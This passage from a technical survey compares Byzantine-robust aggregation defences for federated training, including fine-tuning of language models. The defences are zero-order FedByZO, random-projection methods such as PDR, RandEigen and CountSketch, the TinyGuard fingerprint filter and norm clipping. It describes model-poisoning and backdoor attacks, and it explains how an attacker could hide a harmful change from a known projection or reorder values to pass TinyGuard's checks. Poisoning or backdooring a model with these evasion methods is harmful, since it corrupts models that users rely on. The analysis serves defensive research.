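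| Defence | News, Qwen | News, Llama | Questions, Qwen | Questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 85.7% | 89.2% | 54.1% | 62.5% |
| FoolsGold | 88.0% | 89.6% | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| FLTrust | 87.5% | 90.2% | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| Hypergraph method | 89.0% | 91.4% | 61.1% | 66.5% |

The hypergraph method performed best throughout, but it beat the strongest alternative by only about one percentage point. The difference was clearer in the weights it gave clients. On the news data, it reduced both attackers' weights almost to zero and kept all five honest clients, whereas FoolsGold excluded an honest client for most of the training.

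The method's computation is harder to justify. Its cost formula still contains terms that grow with the square of the number of clients, and the server rebuilds every client's full product. For the 7-billion-parameter example, a network layer that reduces 1.07 billion numbers to 64 would need 69 billion weights, ten times as many as the model itself. The experiments seem to have used the flattened low-rank factors as input instead, which avoids this problem but makes the summary depend on each client's choice of factors. The paper describes the overhead as low without giving running times. Comparing products through r-by-r matrices would be a much simpler starting point.

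### Zero-order fine-tuning

Zero-order fine-tuning avoids gradients. Clients test how the model's error changes when everyone moves the parameters in the same random direction. One round works as follows:

1. The server and the clients generate the same random direction z, a vector of d numbers with length 1, from a shared seed.
2. Each client measures the error F on its own data twice, after shifting the parameters w by a small amount μ along z and then by the same amount the other way.
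3. It computes g = d × (F(w + μz) − F(w − μz)) / (2μ) and sends this single number to the server. The factor d makes g·z a correct estimate of the gradient on average, apart from a small error due to μ.
4. The server combines the clients' numbers into one and sends it back.
5. Everyone multiplies z by that number and by the step size, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

Nobody has to send the direction z, because the same seed and random-number generator always produce the same z. *SeedFlood* (2026) explains that a seed and one number are enough to reconstruct an update of any length. Clients also need less memory because they only run the model forwards and store nothing for computing gradients. *ZorBA* (2026) uses shared seeds for federated fine-tuning on devices with limited memory.

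FedByZO makes step 4 robust. Clients may test several directions per round and send one number for each. The server then applies an ordinary robust rule, such as the trimmed mean or Krum, to these short lists. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Scalable Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Egger, Bakshi and Bitar) introduced the method as FedByZO. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger, Bakshi and Bitar, 2025) calls it CyBeR-0 and gives the proofs and experiments.

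If four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 for one direction z, and a Byzantine client sends −1,000, the trimmed mean is 0.97, close to the honest average of 1.05. The attacker can influence only how far the model moves along z, because everyone already knows the direction. With 100 clients and 64 directions, Krum needs fewer than a million operations, regardless of the model's size. Such short messages are also easier to protect cryptographically.

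The server must apply the rule to the short lists, not to reconstructed gradients, because the trimmed mean of reconstructed gradients may point outside the directions that the clients share. The server would then have to send all d numbers back.

### What FedByZO guarantees

Egger and colleagues prove that training with FedByZO reaches a region where the gradient is small. Their two theorems cover any rule with a finite κ, and allow for heterogeneous data. The first needs a number of directions proportional to d, which would cancel the savings. The second adds the assumption that a client's error changes at no more than a fixed rate as the parameters change. It then needs only

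64 × ln(2(h − 1)TK/Δ)

directions, where h is the number of honest clients, T the number of rounds, K the number of local steps per round, and Δ the permitted chance of failure. For 9 honest clients, 20,000 rounds, one local step and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 1,000 directions. The fine-tuning experiments used one, so neither theorem covers them.

The second theorem's error bound also depends on the model's size, through a term proportional to the step size times d, divided by the number of directions. Keeping that term small for a large model with few directions requires smaller steps and therefore more rounds. Fine-tuning works better in practice than this bound suggests, probably because the useful changes lie in a space of far fewer than d dimensions.

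### Accuracy under attack

Egger and colleagues first trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 40 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, and 64 directions. Without an attack, averaging reached 91.0% accuracy. Under the most damaging attack, the trimmed mean reached 69.9% when applied to the zero-order numbers, but only 41.7% when applied to full gradients. When the server mixed nearest neighbours first, accuracy was almost equal, at 58.9% and 58.5%, under an attack designed for the mixing step. Sending fewer numbers did not weaken the protection in this experiment, though accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points in every case.

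They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with 12 clients, 3 of them Byzantine, on moderately heterogeneous data. Each client sent one number per round, and the server used the trimmed mean. The attacks were small coordinated shifts, inner-product manipulation, sign flipping, and an attack tailored to the trimmed mean. In the tailored attack, the attackers knew every value the honest clients sent.

| Task | No attack | Worst attack |
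|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 92.9% | 91.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| Topic of a question (TREC) | 94.7% | 87.7% |

These results are good given that the attackers make up a quarter of the clients and know everything. But they are the highest accuracies reached during training, averaged over three runs, so the model from the last round could be less accurate. In another test with 16 clients, increasing the number of Byzantine clients from 2 to 4 made little difference to accuracy, but increasing it to 6 lowered accuracy noticeably.

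### The price in rounds and client computation

Zero-order training needs many more rounds because each random direction gives very little information about the gradient. In a sentiment test with 8 clients, Egger and colleagues found similar accuracy for one, two, four and eight directions per round, as long as directions per round times rounds equalled 20,000. An operator can have each client send one number per round for 20,000 rounds or eight per round for 2,500 rounds, but the clients' total work stays the same.

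Each direction requires two error measurements, so every client runs the model forwards 40,000 times. A forward pass needs about a third of the computation of a full training step, so the total is equivalent to roughly 13,000 ordinary steps on batches of the same size. In Jeon and colleagues' experiment, each client took 5,000 training steps over 250 rounds to fine-tune adapters for the same base model and sentiment task, and averaging the factors reached 95.6%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different settings.

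The savings in traffic are large. A single adapter update for the 7-billion-parameter example contains about 210 times as many numbers as a client sends in all 20,000 rounds. But every round adds a delay while messages travel and the server waits for the slowest client. If that delay is one second, it adds up to five and a half hours over 20,000 rounds, compared with about four minutes over 250. Using eight directions per round cuts the 20,000 rounds to 2,500 and the total delay to 42 minutes.

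Zero-order training therefore suits clients with little memory or very slow connections. A hospital with a 100 Mbps connection can upload the example adapter in 0.7 seconds, so it has little reason to accept thousands of extra rounds to avoid that upload.

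## Comparing short projections of the updates

Krum uses only the distances between updates, and iterative filtering uses only their spread along a few directions. A server can estimate both from much shorter vectors, often called sketches, which it gets by multiplying every update by the same random matrix. This operation is called a random projection. In most designs the clients still upload full updates, and the server shortens them only to compare them.

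### Why a random projection keeps distances

Suppose two updates differ by 3 in one coordinate and by 4 in another, so their squared distance is 25. If we give each difference a random sign and add the two, the four equally likely sums are 7, 1, −1 and −7. Their squares are 49, 1, 1 and 49, which average 25. The same holds for any number of coordinates, because the products of different coordinates cancel on average.

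A single sum is a poor estimate, so the server computes k sums, each with new random signs, and divides each by √k. The squared length of the resulting vector is the average of k estimates. Its typical relative error is at most √(2/k), which is 10% for k = 200 and 2.2% for k = 4,096. This bound does not depend on d, the number of entries in the original update.

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma extends the result to a whole set of vectors. For n vectors, a k of order (log n)/ε² keeps every squared pairwise distance between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times its true value, with high probability. k only has to grow logarithmically with n because the chance of a large error in any one distance falls exponentially as k grows, while the number of pairs grows only as n². The error in each distance is proportional to that distance, so a very large Byzantine update does not make the estimated distance between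 two honest updates less accurate.

Sampling k of an update's d coordinates at random is no substitute for projecting the update. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026) point out in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* that the sample misses a change in a single coordinate with probability 1 − k/d. If the server keeps 4,096 of 11 million coordinates, it misses such a change 99.96% of the time. Zuo and colleagues criticise DnC, an earlier defence that samples coordinates, for the same reason.

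### Projected Dimensionality Reduction

Zuo and colleagues use a random projection to speed up existing rules. Their method, Projected Dimensionality Reduction (PDR), works as follows:

1. The server receives the full updates and draws a random matrix P with k rows and d columns. Each entry is zero with probability 1 − 1/s, and otherwise √(s/k) or −√(s/k) with equal probability.
2. It multiplies each update by P, which gives n vectors of k numbers.
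3. It runs a distance-based rule on these short vectors and records the weight that the rule gives each client. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.
4. It applies those weights to the full updates and adds up the results.

Krum gives one client a weight of 1 and the others 0, so the server returns that client's full update. For the geometric median, Weiszfeld's algorithm computes the weights.

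The tests used 50 clients, 5 or 15 of them Byzantine, and three image datasets (CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet) with two degrees of heterogeneity. Training lasted 100 rounds, with k = 4,096 and s = 8. The attacks were random noise, sign flipping, small coordinated shifts and inner-product manipulation. Krum took 7.6 to 9.4 seconds per aggregation without PDR and less than 0.25 seconds with it.

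The next table gives results on TinyImageNet with the milder heterogeneity when 15 clients used small coordinated shifts. Maximum correntropy aggregation (MCA) is a weighted average that gives much less weight to distant updates.

| Rule | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with PDR | Time alone | Time with PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 31.6% | 29.6% | 8.7 s | 0.17 s |
| Bulyan | 49.7% | 42.7% | 9.1 s | 0.22 s |
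| Geometric median | 54.2% | 54.1% | 2.9 s | 0.24 s |
| MCA | 54.2% | 54.3% | 1.2 s | 0.22 s |

Across all the tests, PDR made Krum about 40 to 120 times faster and the geometric median 4 to 17 times faster. The speedup for MCA ranged from almost nothing to 18 times. Accuracy with the geometric median and MCA usually changed by at most a percentage point on the two harder datasets. Krum's accuracy once rose by 10 points and once fell by 6, which looks more like chance than an effect of the projection. When a rule failed to train the model without PDR, it also failed with it.

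Bulyan lost the most accuracy. With 15 Byzantine clients, its accuracy on TinyImageNet fell by 5 to 8 points wherever training converged. A likely reason is that the method gives each client a single weight, while Bulyan's second step averages a different set of clients in every coordinate. An implementation that keeps only the selection step loses the protection against single-coordinate attacks that Bulyan was designed to provide. Bulyan's guarantee also requires at least 63 clients when 15 are Byzantine, but the tests had only 50.

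### How much accuracy the theorem gives up

PDR's convergence theorem needs a longer projection than the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. The bias can involve all n updates at once, so the projection has to preserve the length of every weighted combination of updates, not only the differences between pairs. Zuo and colleagues require

k ≥ (18/ε²) × (n + 2 ln(2/δ)),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure in one round. The part of the squared-error bound that comes from Byzantine clients then grows by a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

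With k = 4,096, n = 50 and δ = 1%, the smallest ε that satisfies this condition is 0.52, and the factor is 3.1. If the 1% has to cover all 100 rounds, the factor is 3.5. An ε of 0.1 would reduce the factor to 1.2 but would require k ≈ 109,000. The experiments also included k = 1,024, for which the formula gives an ε above 1 and therefore no guarantee, but accuracy was about the same.

The theorem is pessimistic. Under standard theory, the extreme distortions of squared length for a random matrix with normally distributed entries are near (1 ± √(n/k))², or 0.79 and 1.23 here, which makes the factor about 1.6. Krum's choice depends only on the 1,225 pairwise distances, and with 99% probability all of them should be within about 10% of their true values. Projected Krum might pick a different client when two have nearly equal scores, but it is very unlikely to pick one with a much worse score.

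### Where the speed-up comes from

Zuo and colleagues say the projection takes O(nd) operations, the same order as reading the updates. This treats the number of non-zero entries per column of P as a constant. With k = 4,096 and s = 8, that constant is about 512, so the server adds each number in an update to about 512 different sums.

For 50 clients, that makes 25,600 additions per coordinate. Comparing all 1,225 pairs directly takes three operations per pair, or 3,675 per coordinate, so the projection needs about seven times as much arithmetic as the comparison it is meant to replace. Adding clients does not help under the theorem's conditions, which require k to grow in proportion to n. With a fixed s, the projection then takes on the order of n²d operations, as the direct comparison does.

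By this count, PDR should have slowed Krum down. The measured times suggest that the original Krum program was slow. On the processor-only server assumed earlier, which manages 10¹² operations per second, a matrix product would give all the distances between 50 ResNet-18 updates of 11 million numbers in about 0.06 seconds. For VGG16, with 138 million parameters, it would take 0.7 seconds. Yet Krum's measured time hardly varied between these two models and the much smaller MobileNetV3, which is consistent with a program that loops over pairs and spends most of its time on overhead.

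PDR's running times do not track the amount of arithmetic either. In a separate test, Zuo and colleagues varied k from 1,024 to 4,096 and s from 8 to 32, which changes the number of non-zero entries per column from 32 to 512. PDR with Krum took between 0.065 and 0.071 seconds in eight of the nine settings. The ninth took 0.13 seconds, although it used one of the shorter projections. The paper does not specify the hardware or implementation, so these times are not enough to predict how PDR would scale to a larger model. They do show that a better program can make robust aggregation much faster, but a matrix product would also achieve this, without any approximation.

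### Cheaper projections

CountSketch is a projection that takes far less work. It assigns each coordinate at random to one of k positions, gives it a random sign, and adds it to the running sum at that position. With two positions, the differences of 3 and 4 in the example go to different positions half of the time, and the squared length is exactly 25. Otherwise they share a position, and the squared length is 49 or 1 equally often, so the average is again 25.

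Each number is now added only once, so 50 clients need 50 additions per coordinate instead of 25,600. When the differences between updates are spread over many coordinates, this method is about as accurate as a dense random matrix with the same k. It can fail when a difference is concentrated in two coordinates. With k = 4,096, the two coordinates share a position with probability 1/4,096, and their differences can then cancel completely. Adding each coordinate to several positions makes this failure much rarer but increases the number of additions proportionally.

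Shestakov and colleagues compare other ways to avoid a huge random matrix. One flips signs at random, mixes all the coordinates with a fast transform, and keeps k of the results, using about d log d operations in total. Their preferred method uses the fact that most parameters form matrices. For a weight matrix X, the server draws two small random matrices, S₁ and S₂, and computes S₁XS₂ᵀ.

Compressing one ResNet-18 update to half its original length and restoring it took 6.5 milliseconds on a GPU with the two-matrix method, which needed 70 megabytes for its random matrices. The fast transform took between 9 and 55 milliseconds, depending on the version. The paper lists an ordinary dense matrix at 12 seconds and 37 terabytes, more than any GPU can hold. It leaves out CountSketch because standard PyTorch operations do not readily support it.

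The two-matrix method also suits LoRA adapters. The product of a client's factors is BA, and

S₁(BA)S₂ᵀ = (S₁B)(AS₂ᵀ).

The server can therefore sketch the product without forming it, and the result does not depend on how the client split the product into B and A. Shestakov and colleagues did not test this use. Computing the exact distances between products already takes little time for a few hundred clients, so the sketch would mainly help with many thousands.

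Large models may require a separate projection for each layer. Shestakov and colleagues prove that this is safe if the server joins the short vectors end to end and compares the combined vectors. The relative error in the total squared length is then at most an average of the layers' errors, weighted toward layers with larger updates. Running a separate robust rule on each layer's sketch would bring back the weakness of chunked filtering.

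### Keeping the random matrix secret

Projecting millions of numbers down to a few thousand maps many different updates to the same sketch, which an attacker who knows the projection matrix can exploit. For example, if a row of the matrix adds two coordinates with equal signs, the attacker can add 1,000 to one and subtract 1,000 from the other without changing the sum. With k rows and d coordinates, at least d − k independent changes leave the whole sketch unchanged. A Byzantine client could add an enormous change of this kind to an honest-looking update and still receive the same weight, which PDR would then apply to the full, harmful update.

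The server must therefore keep the random seed secret until it has received every update. Zuo and colleagues suggest using a new matrix in each round to resist adaptive attacks. This also prevents clients from learning about the matrix by watching which updates the server selects. None of their four attacks was designed to target the projection.

### Why coordinate-wise rules do not fit

Projection does not help the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean. Each entry in a sketch mixes values from many coordinates, so an extreme value in one coordinate affects many entries, and the server cannot tell from any single entry which coordinate the value came from. These rules also choose different clients in different coordinates, so they do not give each client a single weight that the server could apply to its full update.

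The server could instead take the median of the sketches and multiply it by the transpose of the random matrix to get back d numbers. The result is correct on average but very noisy. According to Shestakov and colleagues, restoring a vector from a Gaussian projection this way multiplies its expected squared length by (d + k + 1)/k. For 11 million coordinates and k = 4,096, the restored vector would be about 52 times as long as the original, and nearly all of it would be noise. There is little reason to accept this noise, because coordinate-wise rules don't compare pairs of updates and already need close to nd operations.

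### RandEigen

RandEigen applies a random projection to iterative filtering. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* presents it as the first strong aggregator whose computation grows almost linearly with the size of the input. The operator supplies the Byzantine fraction, here written as b, and the server then takes these steps:

1. It sets k = 100 ln d and multiplies the updates by a random matrix with normally distributed entries. For 262,000 parameters k is about 1,250, and for 134 million it is about 1,870.
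2. It computes the k-by-k covariance matrix of the short vectors and finds the direction of greatest variance with the power method, which takes about 40 multiplications.
3. It stops if the variance along that direction differs from the previous pass by no more than one part in 100,000. It also stops after 2bn passes, or when no more than (1 − 5b)n updates are left.
4. Otherwise, it measures how far each short vector lies from the average along that direction. It removes each update with a probability proportional to this distance, so the furthest one always goes, and begins another pass.
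5. At the end, it averages the full versions of the updates that remain.

The stopping rule in step 3 replaces the fixed variance threshold that HiDRA exploits. The limit on removals is less helpful. When a fifth of the clients are Byzantine, as in most of the tests, (1 − 5b)n is zero and the limit doesn't guarantee that any honest updates are kept.

### What RandEigen guarantees

The theorem covers a Byzantine fraction b of up to 1/12, or 8 clients in 100. If V is the honest updates' variance in their most variable direction, the expected bias is at most

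√20 × (2/b + 2) × √V.

RandEigen's limit does not depend on d, but it is 121√V for 8 Byzantine clients in 100. CAF, the filter by Allouah and colleagues, has a limit of about 0.92√V for 10 Byzantine clients in 100. With a single Byzantine client, RandEigen's limit rises to about 900√V, although one attacker should be able to do less damage than eight. RandEigen probably performs far better than its proof guarantees.

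The proof's bound on the effect of the projection is also weak at the sizes tested. For a model with d parameters, the chance that the projection changes a client's removal probability by more than 0.11 is at most 8/d^0.225. This is 48% for a model with 262,000 parameters and still 5% for one with 7 billion.

### RandEigen's timings

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* mainly compares RandEigen with filtering in chunks of 1,000 coordinates. With 100 clients and image classifiers of about 262,000 parameters, RandEigen took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per training step and chunked filtering took 32 to 42 seconds, about 15 times as long. With chunks of about 9,000 coordinates, filtering took over 300 times as long as RandEigen, because the work for chunked filtering grows with the square of the chunk size.

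Chunked filtering is a slow baseline. With 100 clients, the n-by-n table of inner products gives the exact direction of greatest variance in about 2n²d operations. RandEigen's projection alone takes about 2ndk operations, which is over 12 times as many because k is 1,250 here.

A second set of timings comes from 20 clients fine-tuning BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters. RandEigen took 1.6 to 1.8 seconds, less than for the image classifiers. BERT has 512 times as many parameters as the classifiers, and its test used a fifth as many clients and a somewhat larger k, so the projection should have needed about 150 times as much work. The paper does not explain why it took less time. Chunked filtering also took about as long for BERT as for the small classifiers, although it should have needed about a hundred times as much work. Three of the BERT times for chunked and no-regret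 filtering match times for the classifiers to the hundredth of a second, so some numbers may have been copied from one table to the other. The BERT timings are therefore poor evidence that RandEigen scales to large models.

### RandEigen under attack

The protection results look better than the timing results. The next table shows them for the case where a fifth of the clients are Byzantine. A good defence has high accuracy in the first three rows and a low attacker success rate in the last two.

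| Attack and task | Measure | No defence | Chunked filtering | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDRA, MNIST | accuracy | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| HiDRA, Fashion-MNIST | accuracy | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Attack designed for the trimmed mean, MNIST | accuracy | 14.7% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Targeted misclassification, MNIST | attacker's success | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Backdoor in word embeddings, BERT | attacker's success | 100% | 9.1% | 6.6% |

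Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. In these tests it worked with up to a third of clients Byzantine, although the theorem covers only up to 1/12. With more than a third Byzantine, either accuracy dropped sharply or backdoors succeeded as often as without a defence.

The results against HiDRA call for some caution. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* acknowledges that it tested a version of HiDRA tuned to the threshold of the older filters, which makes the attack's updates easy to spot for a filter without a threshold. No attack in these tests was tuned to RandEigen's stopping rule. The paper also excludes attacks that shift each step slightly but add up to harm over many rounds.

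### Splitting large layers again

Huang and colleagues also had to split updates when they used RandEigen on Pythia language models with up to 410 million parameters. They filtered each layer separately, but still had to divide the largest layers by factors of 8 or 16 to fit on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Even the embedding layer of the 70-million-parameter model had to be divided.

The random matrix probably caused the problem. That embedding layer has about 26 million parameters, so k is about 1,700. At 4 bytes per entry, the matrix would take up about 175 gigabytes, whereas the covariance matrix of the short vectors takes up only 12 megabytes. For a full update of 7 billion numbers, the random matrix would take up over 60 terabytes.

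Filtering the pieces separately weakens the guarantee in the same way as chunking. The server can avoid this by generating the random matrix from a seed, one block at a time. It multiplies each block of coordinates by the matching block of the matrix, adds the short vectors, and filters once at the end. With 30 clients, as in these experiments, a 30-by-30 table of inner products would be simpler and exact.

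### Sending only the sketch

If clients compute the projection themselves, they can upload k numbers instead of d. Grad-BANT, the defence that Shestakov and colleagues propose, works this way. In each round, the server sends the model and a random seed. Each client generates the matrix S from the seed, multiplies its gradient by S and returns the short vector y. The server also has a loss function of its own, f₀, measured on data it trusts, and gives each client the score

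(S∇f₀)·y − (Lγ/2) × ‖Sᵀy‖²,

where ∇f₀ is the gradient of f₀, γ is the step size and L limits how quickly that gradient can change. Sᵀy is the client's message restored to full length. A positive score means that a step along this restored message alone would certainly reduce the server's own loss. The server ignores clients with negative scores and weights the rest by their scores, smoothed over the rounds.

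Byzantine clients in Grad-BANT know S, but they cannot use it to hide part of an update from the server's scoring. Each client contributes only k numbers, and the server scores the same restored vector that it will add to the model. PDR instead applies its weights to full updates, which may contain parts that the sketch does not capture.

Noise in the restored vectors reduces the saving in traffic. Sending half as many numbers triples the restored vectors' expected squared length, so the convergence theorem requires smaller steps. For strong compression, the permitted step size shrinks roughly in proportion to k/d. Messages that are 100 times shorter may then need about 100 times as many rounds, so the total traffic under this worst-case bound hardly changes. Zero-order fine-tuning similarly uses shorter messages but needs more rounds.

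### When a projection is worth using

The next table compares the per-coordinate work when clients send full updates of 7 billion numbers. It omits comparisons between the short vectors, which take little time.

| Method | 100 clients | 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inner products, one matrix product | 20,000 | 200 million |
| PDR's matrix with k = 4,096 and s = 8 | 51,200 | 5.1 million |
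| RandEigen's matrix with k = 2,270 | 450,000 | 45 million |
| CountSketch | 100 | 10,000 |

PDR's matrix needs less arithmetic than the exact products only when there are more than about 256 clients. For RandEigen's matrix, the threshold is about 2,270 clients. With 10,000 clients, PDR's theorem would require k to be more than 180,000, which would remove most of the advantage.

CountSketch always needs the least arithmetic, but this rarely shortens a round, because the updates usually take much longer to arrive than to compare. Very large rounds are an exception. With 100,000 clients sending adapters of 4.2 million numbers, CountSketch could cut the comparison from 14 minutes to a few seconds.

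In smaller rounds, saving memory is a better reason to use a sketch. The server can compute a CountSketch while an update is still arriving, using a seed that it keeps secret, and then discard the update. At 4 bytes per number, a sketch of 4,096 numbers takes up 16 kilobytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter update. Krum then runs on the sketches, and the selected client resends its update, which the server checks against a stored hash as before. If the client refuses or the hash does not match, the server moves on to the client with the next-lowest score. The server no longer needs a disk to hold the updates, but each round requires one extra upload. Multi-Krum gains much less because up to n − f clients would have to resend their updates.

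## Screening each update by summary statistics

A server can reduce each update to about a dozen summary statistics, such as its length and the spread of its values, and remove the clients whose statistics look unusual. It never compares two full updates, so the work grows only with nd. But these statistics contain little information about an update's direction, which largely determines whether it harms the model.

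### How TinyGuard works

TinyGuard, which Mahdavi and colleagues published in February 2026, filters the updates before FedAvg averages them:

1. The server computes a "fingerprint" of each update. It contains the Euclidean length, the sum of absolute values, the largest absolute value, each layer's share of the length, and the mean, variance and skewness (lopsidedness) of the values. It also contains the fraction of values that are almost zero and the share of the total absolute value held by the k largest entries.
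2. It takes the median of each feature over all clients. These medians form the centre.
3. It gives each client a score, the Euclidean distance between its fingerprint and the centre.
4. It removes every client whose score exceeds the median score by more than λ times the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a score from the median score. λ is usually between 2 and 3.
5. It averages the remaining updates.

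If seven clients have scores of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 40, the median is 3 and the MAD is 1. With λ = 2.5, the threshold is 5.5 and the server removes only the last client.

Computing the fingerprints takes O(nd) operations, and scoring them takes almost none. But the server cannot set the threshold until it has every fingerprint, so it has to store all the updates and read them again to average them. For 100 updates of 7 billion numbers, reading them twice takes 1.4 seconds on the accelerator assumed earlier, the same as Krum with a matrix product. TinyGuard is faster only in much larger rounds. With 10,000 clients, it would need about 2 minutes and Krum about 4 hours.

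### Accuracy in the experiments

Mahdavi and colleagues simulated 50 clients, 20% of them Byzantine, with heterogeneous data. They tested the four simple attacks described at the start on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The largest model was the vision transformer mentioned earlier, with 22 million parameters and LoRA adapters. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four attacks.

| Model and data | TinyGuard | Krum | Trimmed mean |
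|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 96.7% | 75.8% | 95.9% |
| Convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 79.0% | 49.5% | 78.2% |
| Small transformer, MNIST | 74.9% | 73.4% | 77.5% |
| Small transformer, Fashion-MNIST | 73.6% | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| 22-million-parameter transformer with LoRA, Fashion-MNIST | 69.9% | 63.5% | 70.4% |

TinyGuard beat Krum throughout, but the trimmed mean beat TinyGuard on all three transformers. The results tables leave out undefended FedAvg, so it is hard to tell how much the filter contributed. Plain averaging might have worked under some of these attacks. If a fifth of the clients reverse their updates without enlarging them, the average keeps roughly its direction and shrinks to about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its original length. If a fifth multiply their updates by five, the average grows to 1.8 times its original length.

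Mahdavi and colleagues make claims about billion-parameter models, but they acknowledge that they tested nothing above 22 million parameters and leave timings on larger models to future work. Even in their largest test, Krum compared only 220,000 numbers per client. Comparing all 1,225 pairs of clients takes about 8 × 10⁸ operations, or less than a millisecond on the processor-only server assumed earlier.

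### What the fingerprint leaves out

Reversing the sign of an update changes only two features, the mean and the skewness, because the others don't depend on sign. Reordering the values within a layer changes none of the features, because they depend only on which values the layer contains, not their order. But a reordered update applies those values to different weights in the model and can point in almost any direction.

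The features also have very different scales, and the published formulas do not rescale them before computing distances. Suppose an update has 220,000 values that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001. The sum of absolute values is about 176, the Euclidean length is 0.47, and the largest value is about 0.005. Each layer's share lies between 0 and 1. A 1% difference in the sum of absolute values therefore moves the fingerprint further than any possible change in one layer's share. If the code follows the formulas, TinyGuard effectively checks the sum of absolute values. It would catch large noise and strong scaling but miss a reversed update of ordinary size.

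### A precision of 0.80

The detection results fit this explanation. Mahdavi and colleagues report a "detection precision" of about 0.80 under sign flipping, again with 20% Byzantine clients. It stayed between 0.798 and 0.811 as they raised the number of clients from 50 to 150 and λ from 2.5 to 10, and made the data more heterogeneous. They interpret this as evidence of stable detection.

Precision normally means the share of removed clients that are Byzantine. Quadrupling λ should then cut false alarms and noticeably change the precision, but the precision did not change noticeably. The value of 0.80 also equals the share of honest clients, so if "precision" here means the share of honest clients among those kept, a filter that removes nobody, or removes clients at random, would score 0.80 too. The paper does not report recall, the share of attackers caught, which would settle the question.

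In the same tests, accuracy on MNIST with 50 clients and sign flipping is 67.8%, but the main results give 95.3% for the convolutional network. The lower figure matches the LoRA model's result on Fashion-MNIST, so it may come from a different experiment.

TinyGuard may also remove honest clients when nobody attacks, although Mahdavi and colleagues say it behaves exactly like FedAvg in that case. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 2.5 MADs would exclude about 5% of clients in every round.

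### Can an update match the fingerprint and still do harm?

Mahdavi and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack. The attacker knows the features and searches for an update that has the fingerprint of an honest update but points in a chosen harmful direction. The search adjusts the update in small steps and keeps its length equal to an honest update's. A weight controls how much the attacker values stealth over harm. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the update and the harmful direction. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

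| Weight on stealth | Mean squared difference in fingerprint | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000106 | 0.330 |
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 0.000010 | 0.074 |
| 100 to 10,000 | 0.000009 | 0.071 |

They conclude that it is "mathematically impossible" for an attacker to be both stealthy and effective. But the table shows only that this search did not find such an update, and reordering gives a simple counterexample. Suppose one layer of an honest update is (3, 1, −1, −2), and the attacker wants the opposite, (−3, −1, 1, 2). The attacker can rearrange the honest values to follow the target's order, with the smallest value where the target is smallest and so on, which gives (−2, −1, 1, 3). This has the same fingerprint as the honest layer, and its alignment with the target is 14/15, or about 0.93. For a long layer whose values are spread symmetrically around zero, the alignment would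 be close to 1. A search in small steps is unlikely to find such a rearrangement.

The table's figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Mahdavi and colleagues consider the difference of 0.000106 detectable, but whether the threshold would catch it depends on how much honest fingerprints differ from each other, which they do not report. They call an alignment of 0.07 comparable to random noise, yet two random vectors of 220,000 numbers typically have an alignment of only about 0.002.

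### Limiting the length of every update

If a filter mostly checks size, the server can limit size directly and keep every client. A norm limit, or clipping, shortens any update u that is longer than a limit C:

clipped u = u × min(1, C/‖u‖).

The server then averages the clipped updates. Whatever they send, f Byzantine clients can contribute at most fC/n to the average, so the server doesn't need to identify them. In the five-client example used for Krum, the median length is 3.61. Clipping to that length shrinks the Byzantine update (−8, −8) to (−2.55, −2.55) and slightly shrinks the honest update (1, 4). The bias falls from 2.9 to 1.4, still well above Krum's 0.25.

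The right limit depends on the task. In the *RoFL* (2021) experiments, no model-poisoning attack succeeded when the limit was 1.5 times the median update length, but too tight a limit slowed or harmed training. Targeted attacks were harder to stop than strong untargeted ones. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses the median length as a limit and measures lengths on short projections of the updates, because measuring them on full encrypted updates takes too much computation.

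Whether a norm limit is enough depends largely on how many clients are Byzantine. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) argues that attackers control very few clients in large production systems. Under those conditions, norm limits gave as much protection as rules that take far more computation and memory, and attacks by 1% of clients usually lowered the accuracy of robust systems by less than one percentage point. *FedVal* (2023) warns that attacks still have a relatively large effect when a norm limit is the only defence.

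A norm limit can fail when honest updates are long and noisy, because such updates are often nearly perpendicular to each other and their sum is much shorter than their total length. If 90 honest updates of length C are all perpendicular, their sum has length √90 × C, or about 9.5C. Ten Byzantine clients that all push in the opposite direction contribute 10C and reverse the result. The limit therefore protects best when honest clients broadly agree or attackers are rare.

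### Fixed and adaptive limits

A fixed clipping limit also undermines the guarantees of robust rules. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, proved that clipping at any fixed C before a robust rule leaves it without a finite κ. If all honest clients send the same update, their spread is zero, so a rule with a finite κ must return that update exactly. It can't do so if the update is longer than C, because clipping has already shortened it. In one of their tests, a fixed limit helped against sign flipping but failed completely against label flipping.

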